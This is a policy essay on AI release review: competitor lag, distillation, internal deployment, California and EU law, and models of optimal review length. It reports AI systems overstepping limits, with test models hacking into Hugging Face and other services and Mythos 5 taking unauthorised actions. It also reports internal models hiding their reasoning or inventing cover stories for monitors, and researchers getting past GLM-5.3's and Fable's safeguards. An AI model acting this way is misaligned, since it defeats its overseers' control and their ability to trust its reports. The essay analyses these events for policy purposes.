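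Kimi K3.1 Pro had an unusually short lag. Among the other open-weight models in Raschka's list, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private tests, whose questions aren't available online. Three months may therefore understate the gap in ordinary work.

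In cybersecurity, the subject of Executive Order 14409, the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model and put it six to seven months behind closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested the models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. The lag was four to five months on the tasks and nearly seven on the networks, though the institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

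AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in December. According to its report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, which the company had never opened to the general public. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. This roughly matched David Sacks's prediction in the spring that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months.

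### What a review leaves of the lead

If an independent follower releases a downloadable equivalent L days after a developer finishes a model, a review of R days leaves a public lead of L − R days, during which customers can buy the model but nobody can download an equivalent. The table gives this lead for three values of L: the 64 days that Kimi K3.1 Pro needed, a round 90 days for general ability, and 180 days, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity.

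| Review time | Lead with a 64-day lag | Lead with a 90-day lag | Lead with a 180-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50 days | 76 days | 166 days |
| 30 days | 34 days | 60 days | 150 days |
| 90 days | none: the follower is 26 days ahead | 0 days | 90 days |

The two sides of the dispute should look at different columns. The developer's commercial loss depends on the shorter lags, because customers who want help with programming or accounts care about general ability. The safety benefit depends on when attackers can download an equivalent hacking tool, which takes longer. A 90-day review could use up the whole commercial lead and still end three months before the follower caught up in cybersecurity. The 90 days in the executive order's May draft would have cost developers far more than the 30 days in the version Trump signed.

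These figures overstate the loss if the developer would have spent part of the review period testing the model anyway. Raschka also counts from public release, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The follower arrives on day L in every row. Reviewing an American model delays the open-weight equivalent only if the follower needs the released model to catch up. If the follower works independently, review only determines who can use the American model in the meantime, and it won't keep hacking tools off the internet for longer, as a supporter might hope.

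Even for defenders, part of the wait can be wasted. If the lag is 180 days and only the government has access to the model for the first 30, a hospital has only 150 days left to repair its software. Giving trusted partners access while officials are still testing would avoid that loss.

### Whether followers learn from released models

Followers can learn from a released model by distillation, which means putting a great many questions to it and training their own model on the answers. This matters a good deal to the arithmetic. If s is the share of a review's length by which the follower is also held up, the equivalent arrives on day L + sR and the public lead is

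L − (1 − s)R

If followers learn nothing from released models, s is 0 and the table above is right. If they can't start until the release, s is 1, the developer keeps its full lead, and the open-weight equivalent comes R days later than it would without the review. With a 90-day lag, a 30-day review and an s of one half, the follower arrives on day 105 and the developer's lead is 75 days.

The American government thinks followers learn a great deal from leading models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes their development significantly faster. The companies allegedly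 get around regional bans through a grey market of intermediaries and shared subscriptions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

The agencies don't estimate how many weeks a follower saves, and some of their details are questionable. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. They may have had later versions of V3 in mind.

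The timing of Kimi K3 also suggests limits to what copying can do. In its July report, AISI expected K3's weights at the end of that month. Fable had been on sale for three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot had about a month to collect its answers and train on them. Yet by Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. That put it level with the best public model of late April, about six weeks before Fable went on sale. If Moonshot did train on Fable's answers, that did not quickly give it a model as good as Fable.

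Moonshot denies that K3 depended on distillation and credits its own changes to the model's design. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes an apparent natural test. American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers released no notable flagship model for over two months, which critics took as proof that they had relied on copying. K3.1 Pro then reduced the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on one well-known index, and 佘 regards this as the plainest counterexample to the critics.

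This case is not clear evidence. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the new model was built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it would have inherited whatever K3 had learned from Fable. The two-month gap doesn't prove much either, since gaps between flagship models are common.

The way frontier models are trained also gives reason to expect distillation to work only in part. Developers now rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes. A model that imitates good answers gets less of that practice. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that imitation degrades badly over long tasks, though it may still produce good test scores. The longer lags on private tests fit this explanation, but the paper treats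 the value of copying as an open question.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence that followers can catch up without access to the leading model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Z.ai had little chance to query it at scale. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that about five months later GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could also create working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users, at about $1,000 each.

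Z.ai could still have learned from other American models, and the agencies accuse it of copying GPT-5.5. So s is probably above 0, but the Mythos example suggests it is well below 1. A release review may delay a follower by some fraction of the review's length, but nobody has measured that fraction. The effect should be larger when only a few vetted organisations have the model, because followers can't reach it through the intermediaries and shared subscriptions. A developer that detects copying on its own servers can get some of the same benefit without making ordinary customers wait.

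### Whether developers would leave

There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving abroad to escape a release review. Anthropic had more reason to leave than anyone after June, but it sold shares in the United States instead. A few months is too short to rule out that new laboratories or researchers are gradually moving abroad, so the argument has to rest mostly on what a developer would gain by moving.

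Moving abroad would gain a developer little if the rule applied to sales. Suppose Congress required every developer to pass a review before offering a model to American customers, as Demis Hassabis proposes for the compulsory stage of his scheme. A company that moved to Abu Dhabi would still need to pass, unless it gave up those customers. The EU already regulates foreign companies this way. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains that a foreign developer that places a model on the European market must appoint a representative there. In GovAI's cases, four companies based in the United States responded to European data protection law by launching late or staying out of the market, but kept their headquarters where they were.

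Developers would have a stronger reason to move abroad if they needed a licence to train a model, because they could avoid it by training elsewhere and still sell to Americans. But most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, and a company that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing can't easily take its contracts with it. The US government can also bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, so it can probably stop a company from moving such models overseas.

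A developer that moves abroad might face rules there too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that American states and foreign governments broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI but disagree on definitions and on whom the rules cover. A developer could gain from those differences, but it might exchange a 30-day review for some other obligation.

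Development could shift abroad without anybody relocating if foreign governments stopped trusting American models and paid for their own. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that he expected ambitious economies, such as those in the Middle East, to do this. South Korea has a state-backed competition to build Korean-language models. These efforts are evidence of demand for independence, but most countries are far from the frontier. Gordon reports that Japan was considering another American supplier, OpenAI, for its cyber defences.

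Rules on sales are much less effective against open weights. After DeepSeek became popular in January 2025, regulators in 13 jurisdictions investigated it, and Italy banned its app within 72 hours. CEPS notes that people could still download the weights, including from the US-based site Hugging Face, and suggests placing legal duties on such sites. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need to move abroad, because people in other countries can download them anyway.

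The American review makes open weights slightly more attractive to developers because it does not currently cover them. A company could avoid a wait by publishing its model's weights, but it would give up most of the income from selling access to the model. That sacrifice makes sense for a business that earns its money elsewhere, such as Amazon, which sells computing. There is no evidence that Amazon published Ergo to avoid the review.

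### China's own rules on release

Chinese developers can't release whatever they like at home, although the fear of losing ground to China often rests on the idea that they can. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the big chatbot companies complete this process before they launch, which makes it closer to a licence than anything in Executive Order 14409.

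But the Chinese process examines different dangers. The Measures mainly govern what a service tells the public, and require content to uphold "core socialist values". They don't set a threshold for hacking ability or give banks and hospitals early access. They also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public, so companies have considerable freedom to publish weights for the rest of the world.

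The measured lags already include any delay the Chinese process causes. If registration held up Kimi K3.1 Pro by two weeks, Moonshot could have been 50 days behind without it, and American developers have been benefiting from the difference. The lag would grow if China began testing models for hacking ability before release, and shrink if it relaxed its existing rules.

Moonshot voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. It offered the model on its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Maier reports that the company also measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI found the model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking its three simulated networks.

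## Whether holding back a release slows development

Requiring a licence to release a model doesn't stop a developer from training the next one, so it addresses the concern that AI is advancing too fast only if delaying a release also slows work inside the company. A delay could do this by reducing the developer's income, depriving it of user feedback, or making it attend to safety sooner. All three effects look weak for the biggest developers in 2026.

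### How a late release could slow the next model

A developer that sells a model later has less money for its next training run, but the loss is small for a large developer. If a week's delay cost Anthropic $129 million in sales, a 30-day hold would cost it about $550 million, or 0.4% of its cash, investments and available credit. A smaller company might have to postpone a training run, so the loss of income slows the followers more than the leaders.

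A delay can help research. Suppose a company uses half its computing power for research and has set aside another tenth to serve customers of its new model. If officials hold the model for 30 days and the company lends that tenth to its researchers, the researchers have a fifth more computing power for the month.

A late release also postpones what developers learn from their customers, although employees can supply many of the same lessons. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, Axios reports, so its own engineers can find out how well a new model programs. Outsiders who attack a model's safeguards are harder to replace, and they got past Fable's within days of its release. Losing their help slows work on safety more than work on capability, the opposite of what supporters of a slower pace want.

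A developer that expects an examination may also move staff and computers to safety work earlier. This should slow development only if careless developers would fail the examination, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't set a standard that anyone could fail.

The clearest case in 2026 of a safety finding that slowed a model came from a company's own rules. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, required the slowdown long before any release.

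### What companies keep for themselves

A company can use a model internally before the public has access to it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The internal use that matters most for the pace of AI is research, because a model that helps design its successor speeds up the successor's arrival.

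In June Anthropic's researchers were using both Fable and the more powerful Mythos to automate much of their work, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Outsiders couldn't do the same, because Mythos wasn't on general sale and Fable had safeguards that blocked its use for developing frontier models. Anthropic said it didn't want foreign adversaries using Claude to erode America's advantage. Holding back a release similarly denies rivals a research tool that the developer keeps.

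Transformer also mentions a more hopeful interpretation, in which a company with a big lead can more easily stop and use its computing power for safety. That is possible, but a release licence would not require the company to stop.

Review also widens the gap between what a company has and what the public sees. Say the company uses a model for g days before handing it over, and the review takes R days. If a new generation appears inside the company every T days, its own best model is ahead of the public's by

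(g + R) / T

generations. With 30 days of internal use and a 30-day review, that is a third of a generation when T is 180. If automated research cut T to 30 days, the same wait would put the company two generations ahead. Officials would then be examining a model that its maker had already replaced.

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI apparently both had models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the companies. They also said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

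These sources are anonymous, so readers cannot easily verify what they say about the unreleased models.

This gap opened without a licensing law, because the companies struggled to make their best models safe enough to sell. A strict licence could widen it by making internal use more attractive. One idea under discussion, according to Mills, is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders some of the benefit through products for business and science. A licence required only for releasing the model itself might never apply to a company that did this. The danger would remain, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

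### The July break-in and the pauses that followed

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on public sale that month, also took part. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also got into four other outside services.

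Release review doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. GPT-5.6 went through a government review, but OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the July test to measure the models' full abilities. A reviewer who found the public version's safeguards excellent would have learned nothing about how well OpenAI contained its own experiments.

OpenAI's response slowed research directly. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Work on customer products continued, Forlini reports, so the pause did almost the opposite of what a release licence does. It was the first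 time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for the company. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense, and uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

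Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The two companies paused within weeks of each other, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training at short notice, but weaker evidence that it would do so while its closest rival kept going. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of such improvised decisions.

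### Rules that would reach the research itself

People who want slower development need a rule that applies before release. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed". The same week, Anthropic proposed a power to block releases, but that power would not clearly cover training.

| Rule | What it would slow | Main cost | How officials could check |
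|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release | Public access to a model | Late sales and late benefits to users | Look at what is on sale |
| Permission before large training runs | Every large model, including internal ones | Idle computers and a delay that grows with each generation | Records from data centres and chip suppliers |
| Reports on internal use | Nothing directly | Staff time and some risk of leaks | Audits and whistleblowers |
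| Limits on automated AI research | The step from one generation to the next | Slower safety research as well | Logs of what models do inside the company |

Officials would have to grant permission to train before there was a model to test. OpenAI's handling of its largest run suggests a partial remedy. Officials could let a developer begin with small runs, then decide whether to approve the large one after seeing how the smaller models behave. This would give them some evidence, although a larger model may do things that the smaller ones did not.

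Such a rule also needs a size threshold. California's AI law sets one at 10^26 calculations and counts any later reinforcement learning towards that total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages. A training licence could copy this method. But a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power, and lowering it would also cover many harmless ones.

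A limit on automated research would most directly address the worry behind "Pacing the Frontier". A government might cap the computing power that AI agents spend on AI research, or require a person to approve each important change to a training method. But officials would struggle to tell a programmer's assistant from an automated researcher at a company where Claude writes most of the code. The limit could also delay useful work, since OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

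Anthropic's safeguards on Fable suggest that software can recognise and block at least some AI research, though Anthropic applied them only to its customers, not to its own staff. To check a company's internal work, inspectors would need records of what its models had been doing. OpenAI's new monitoring system could produce such records, since it examines the models' actions and written reasoning. But the records might not be reliable. Mills was told that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people watching them.

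Reporting on internal use is much less burdensome and easier to start. It wouldn't slow development by itself, but without it officials can't know when a stronger rule is necessary.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, expressly covers internal use. Its strictest duties apply to developers that train models above the 10^26 threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they review their safeguards before they release a model or "use it extensively internally" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must also address the risk that a model will get around the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

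A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists a confidential portal for these summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests. A developer must publish a detailed report on a new model only when it lets outsiders use the model, so a purely internal model never needs one.

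No official has to approve internal use, but the law requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If that framework included a promise to pause training, the developer would have to keep the promise or change the framework. It may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report accidents might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts too, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that none of these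 applied.

A year after the law passed, Ziosi et al. (2026) concluded in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California still had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents, and that it also needed a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's law doesn't explicitly cover internal models, and two of its exemptions suggest that it often doesn't apply to them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The duties on general-purpose models also begin when a company places the model on the market, which seems to exclude a model that nobody outside the company can use.

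Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, argues that the Act nevertheless covers most internal use:

1. To do useful work, a model usually has to be part of a larger system with access to tools and data.
2. A company puts such a system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, a general-purpose model inside such a system counts as being on the market.
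4. Article 2(8) then no longer applies, because it protects only the work done before that point.
5. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either if the company uses the model to improve its products.

The argument is reasonable but has weak points. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act also excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", as long as these aren't essential to what it sells and don't affect people's rights. Purely scientific research is also hard to identify, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. A model that only employees in San Francisco use may not be in service in the EU, though Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply if their European colleagues use its output.

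The July incidents have made this a practical dispute. The models were in a test, which Article 2(8) seems to exempt, but the exemption doesn't extend to testing in the real world. Nobody has settled whether it covers a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption does cover such incidents.

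European officials have also had trouble finding out what companies are doing. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of [the Hugging Face incident] from a corporate blog".

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its first requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't escape. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

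Even read broadly, the Act wouldn't make a company wait for an official's approval before training or using a model. The nearest thing to a training licence is in the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves.

### What release review can still do

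Release review can protect the public from released models without slowing research. Anyone with an account can try to misuse GPT-5.6, but a criminal would have to steal OpenAI's research model before misusing it. Testing the public model and giving hospitals time to fix their software reduces the danger from ordinary customers, even if OpenAI keeps training other models in the meantime.

Because research continues while a release is held back, the days lost to foreign rivals don't add up from one model to the next, which is an advantage for people who want delay for these reasons.

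A licensing delay doesn't protect against a model that is stolen or escapes during a test before the developer submits it for review. Reviewers may also get an outdated view of the frontier if they see only the models that companies choose to sell. They could reduce that problem by asking each developer, during the review, which stronger models it already uses and for what. Asking needn't lengthen the wait, and the answer would show reviewers how far the model under review is behind the company's best.

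## How long a review should take

A review should continue until the loss from one more day of delay equals the harm that day is likely to prevent. Testers tend to find the most problems in the first days, while customers lose about as much from the thirtieth day of waiting as from the first. The published accounts of the bargaining over 14, 30 or 90 days for Executive Order 14409 don't include this comparison.

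### A simple model

Suppose a new AI model has a serious flaw with probability p, and the flaw will do harm worth H unless testers find it before release. They find it by day T with probability

1 − e^(−T/k)

where k is the average number of days they need to find such a flaw. Each day of waiting costs c. This is the loss to everybody, including customers who go without the model, so it isn't the same as the developer's lost sales. A review of T days is then worth

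pH(1 − e^(−T/k)) − cT

which is the expected harm it prevents minus the cost of waiting. The value is highest when

T = k ln(pH / ck)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pH is less than ck, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

In an example with invented numbers, testers need 10 days on average to find a serious flaw, the chance that there is one is 2%, and waiting costs $100 million a day. The best review lasts 10 × ln 2, or about 7 days, if the flaw would do $100 billion of harm, and 10 × ln 20, or about 30 days, if it would do $1 trillion.

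In the $100 billion case, if a week of testing finds nothing, the chance of a hidden flaw falls from 2% to about 1%. If the flaw is there, the testers have roughly a one in ten chance of finding it the next day. Another day of testing would therefore prevent about $100 million of expected harm, which is about what the day costs.

The formula also works backwards. With the same 2% and $100 million, each proposed length is the best one only if the harm is about this large:

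| Review length | Harm, if testers need 10 days on average | Harm, if testers need 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $200 billion | $240 billion |
| 30 days | $1 trillion | $410 billion |
| 90 days | $405 trillion | $3 trillion |

Someone who wants 90 days for tests that usually take 10 must fear a harm greater than three years of world output. If the tests usually take 30 days, a harm of $3 trillion is enough to justify 90. So people who argue over 14, 30 or 90 days mostly disagree about three things they could discuss directly: how likely a serious flaw is, how much harm it would do, and how fast testers could find it.

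The best length for a review also depends on the cost of waiting. The earlier illustrative estimate of Anthropic's lost sales, $129 million a week, comes to about $18 million a day. If the total cost to everybody were only $20 million a day, the best reviews in the example would last 23 and 46 days.

As tests get slower, the best review length rises and then falls. With a possible harm of $1 trillion, it rises from 30 days to 57 when testers need 30 days on average to find a problem. It peaks at 74 days, so no testing speed would justify a 90-day review at these numbers. It falls to zero once testers need 200 days, because they then find too little each day to justify the cost of waiting. A zero means only that these tests aren't worth waiting for, and the model may still be unsafe. Officials might still want better tests, or might refuse the release altogether, which the formula doesn't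 allow for.

Hiring more testers can make a review shorter or more likely to find a flaw. If a bigger team finds flaws twice as fast, the 30-day review shrinks to 18 days. The 7-day review stays at 7 days, but the team's chance of finding the flaw rises from one in two to three in four.

Officials won't know the harm, H, and underestimating it costs more than overestimating it. If they choose a 30-day review when H is $100 billion, they lose about $1.4 billion compared with the best choice. If they choose 7 days when H is $1 trillion, they lose about $6.7 billion. An official who thinks both values of H are equally likely should choose 24 days.

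In the model, the developer fixes whatever the testers find. This assumption is generous, because British testers found new ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round. If developers fixed only half the flaws, the 30-day review would shrink to 23 days and the 7-day review would not be worth holding. The model also leaves out the follower lag, beyond which a review prevents much less harm.

### Harm that nobody can undo

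A developer can sell a late model next month, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, show why this makes waiting more valuable. In their model of the economy, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. An industry should switch only when its immediate gain is larger than

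chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more industries switch. Adoption should therefore start slowly and then speed up. Private firms switch too early because they ignore part of the damage they would do to others.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a better technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. In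 industries where the damage would be small, a faster-improving technology should spread faster.

Those decades are not a reason for a long review. In the same example, 30 days without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to about 19.93%. An official who only waited would learn almost nothing, so a short review is useful only if people test or repair things during it.

The point about harm that can't be undone does apply to frontier AI, and is a reason to review an open-weight model for longer than one that stays on the developer's servers. Current American practice is the opposite. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest letting industries that could do little damage with a new technology use it immediately, while riskier industries wait. Anthropic did something similar when it released Fable with its hacking abilities blocked.

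### Learning that needs real users

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. In his model AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods, and with probability p it also does damage d, which is greater than b. If everybody uses it in the first period, they discover whether it is harmful and can stop. Trying it is worthwhile when

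b − pd + w(1 − p)b > 0

where w is the weight people give to the second period. If the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and w is 0.9, trying the technology makes sense as long as the chance of damage is below 39%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25%. (Gans's manuscript has a sign error in its general formula for this limit, so the 39% comes from the condition above.)

If people can't stop using the technology, someone who expects it to do more good than harm should hold back somewhat at first. Someone who expects more harm than good may still want a small trial, because good results could justify wider use.

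Gans argues that laboratories miss harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions use it. A longer review before release would teach officials little about such harms. It would be more useful for hacking, because testers can attack a simulated network without needing any customers, and the first evidence from real use might be a successful attack.

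*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a limit on how widely a company may use or develop a technology at each date. Officials raise or hold the limit as evidence comes in. For instance, 100 organisations might get a model in the first fortnight and 10,000 in the second, with general release after that unless something goes wrong.

They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when officials don't know what the company has learned privately or how far its interests differ from the public's. The reasoning is that a company going slower than the limit has probably seen a reason for caution, so officials needn't push it in either direction. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that officials would always have reason to keep to later. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse the spread of the technology, which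 is truer of open weights than of a model on the developer's servers.

Officials could also skip the wait and make companies pay for the damage afterwards. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It would work poorly for the worst harms, because a company might not be able to pay for them. A $1 trillion disaster would cost nearly seven times the cash, investments and available credit that Anthropic had in September 2026.

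### Lives lost by waiting

Economists often count the cost of delay in money, but delaying a model might also lead to deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model would prevent 100 deaths a day by helping doctors, and that officials value each life at $10 million. Waiting would then cost an extra $1 billion a day, and the 30-day review in the earlier example would shrink to 6 days. Few models could save so many people so soon, because doctors can keep using the previous model and new medicines need years of trials.

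Estimates of how much AI risk is worth taking depend heavily on whether AI would also save lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks what one-time risk of human extinction society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer, the answer is 4.9%, but it rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. The figure is higher because extra years of life do not lose their value as people get richer in the way that extra money does.

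Jones's answers also depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value more slowly, the acceptable risk is 35% even without any medical benefit. These figures don't show how long to wait, because Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024) adds that possibility in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. According to an update from August 2025, an error in the original code had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

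The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the case against waiting most strongly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from illness and ageing. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen the average life unless the chance of killing everybody was above 97%. He counts only people alive now, so the calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations.

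Even so, Bostrom favours a pause in many cases once a sufficiently powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the real system and make quick progress on safety. The best pause often lasts months or a few years, far longer than any review under discussion in Washington. As in the model above, very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is fair to the paper's view of the years before such a system exists, but less fair to its advice for the moment before launch.

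A rough calculation suggests that a short pause can be justified even on Bostrom's terms. About 5.1 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die every 30 days. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a 30-day delay that reduced the chance of killing everybody by more than 0.06 percentage points would, on average, save more people than it lost.

Bostrom also shows that a plan that responds to test results does better than a fixed delay. In his model, testers run a new test each time researchers have cut the risk by another fifth, rather than at set dates. The tests are so crude that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five, but they still help because safe systems launch sooner and dangerous ones wait longer. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he rightly advises readers not to fixate on the specific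 numbers, but this result doesn't depend on them much.

He lists ways a pause could backfire. Two apply directly to release review: officials may replace real safety work with box-ticking, and a temporary restriction may quietly become permanent.

### What deadlines did to drug review

The FDA has worked to deadlines since a 1992 law that also made drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review. It later aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* puts the average review at 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

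Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied how the FDA's review deadlines affected safety with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they looked at how approval times changed after the deadlines began, using all new kinds of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Approvals started to bunch just before the deadline. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported that the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline since 1993. Of these, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of the 216 other drugs it approved in those years.

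These percentages come from only about 20 drugs with problems. FDA staff disputed the data, and the journal published a correction later in 2008, so the exact figures are unreliable. Hurried reviewers may not be the whole explanation either, since difficult drugs probably take until the deadline while easy ones are approved early. A more recent survey of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the connection between deadlines and decision quality only "a potential link".

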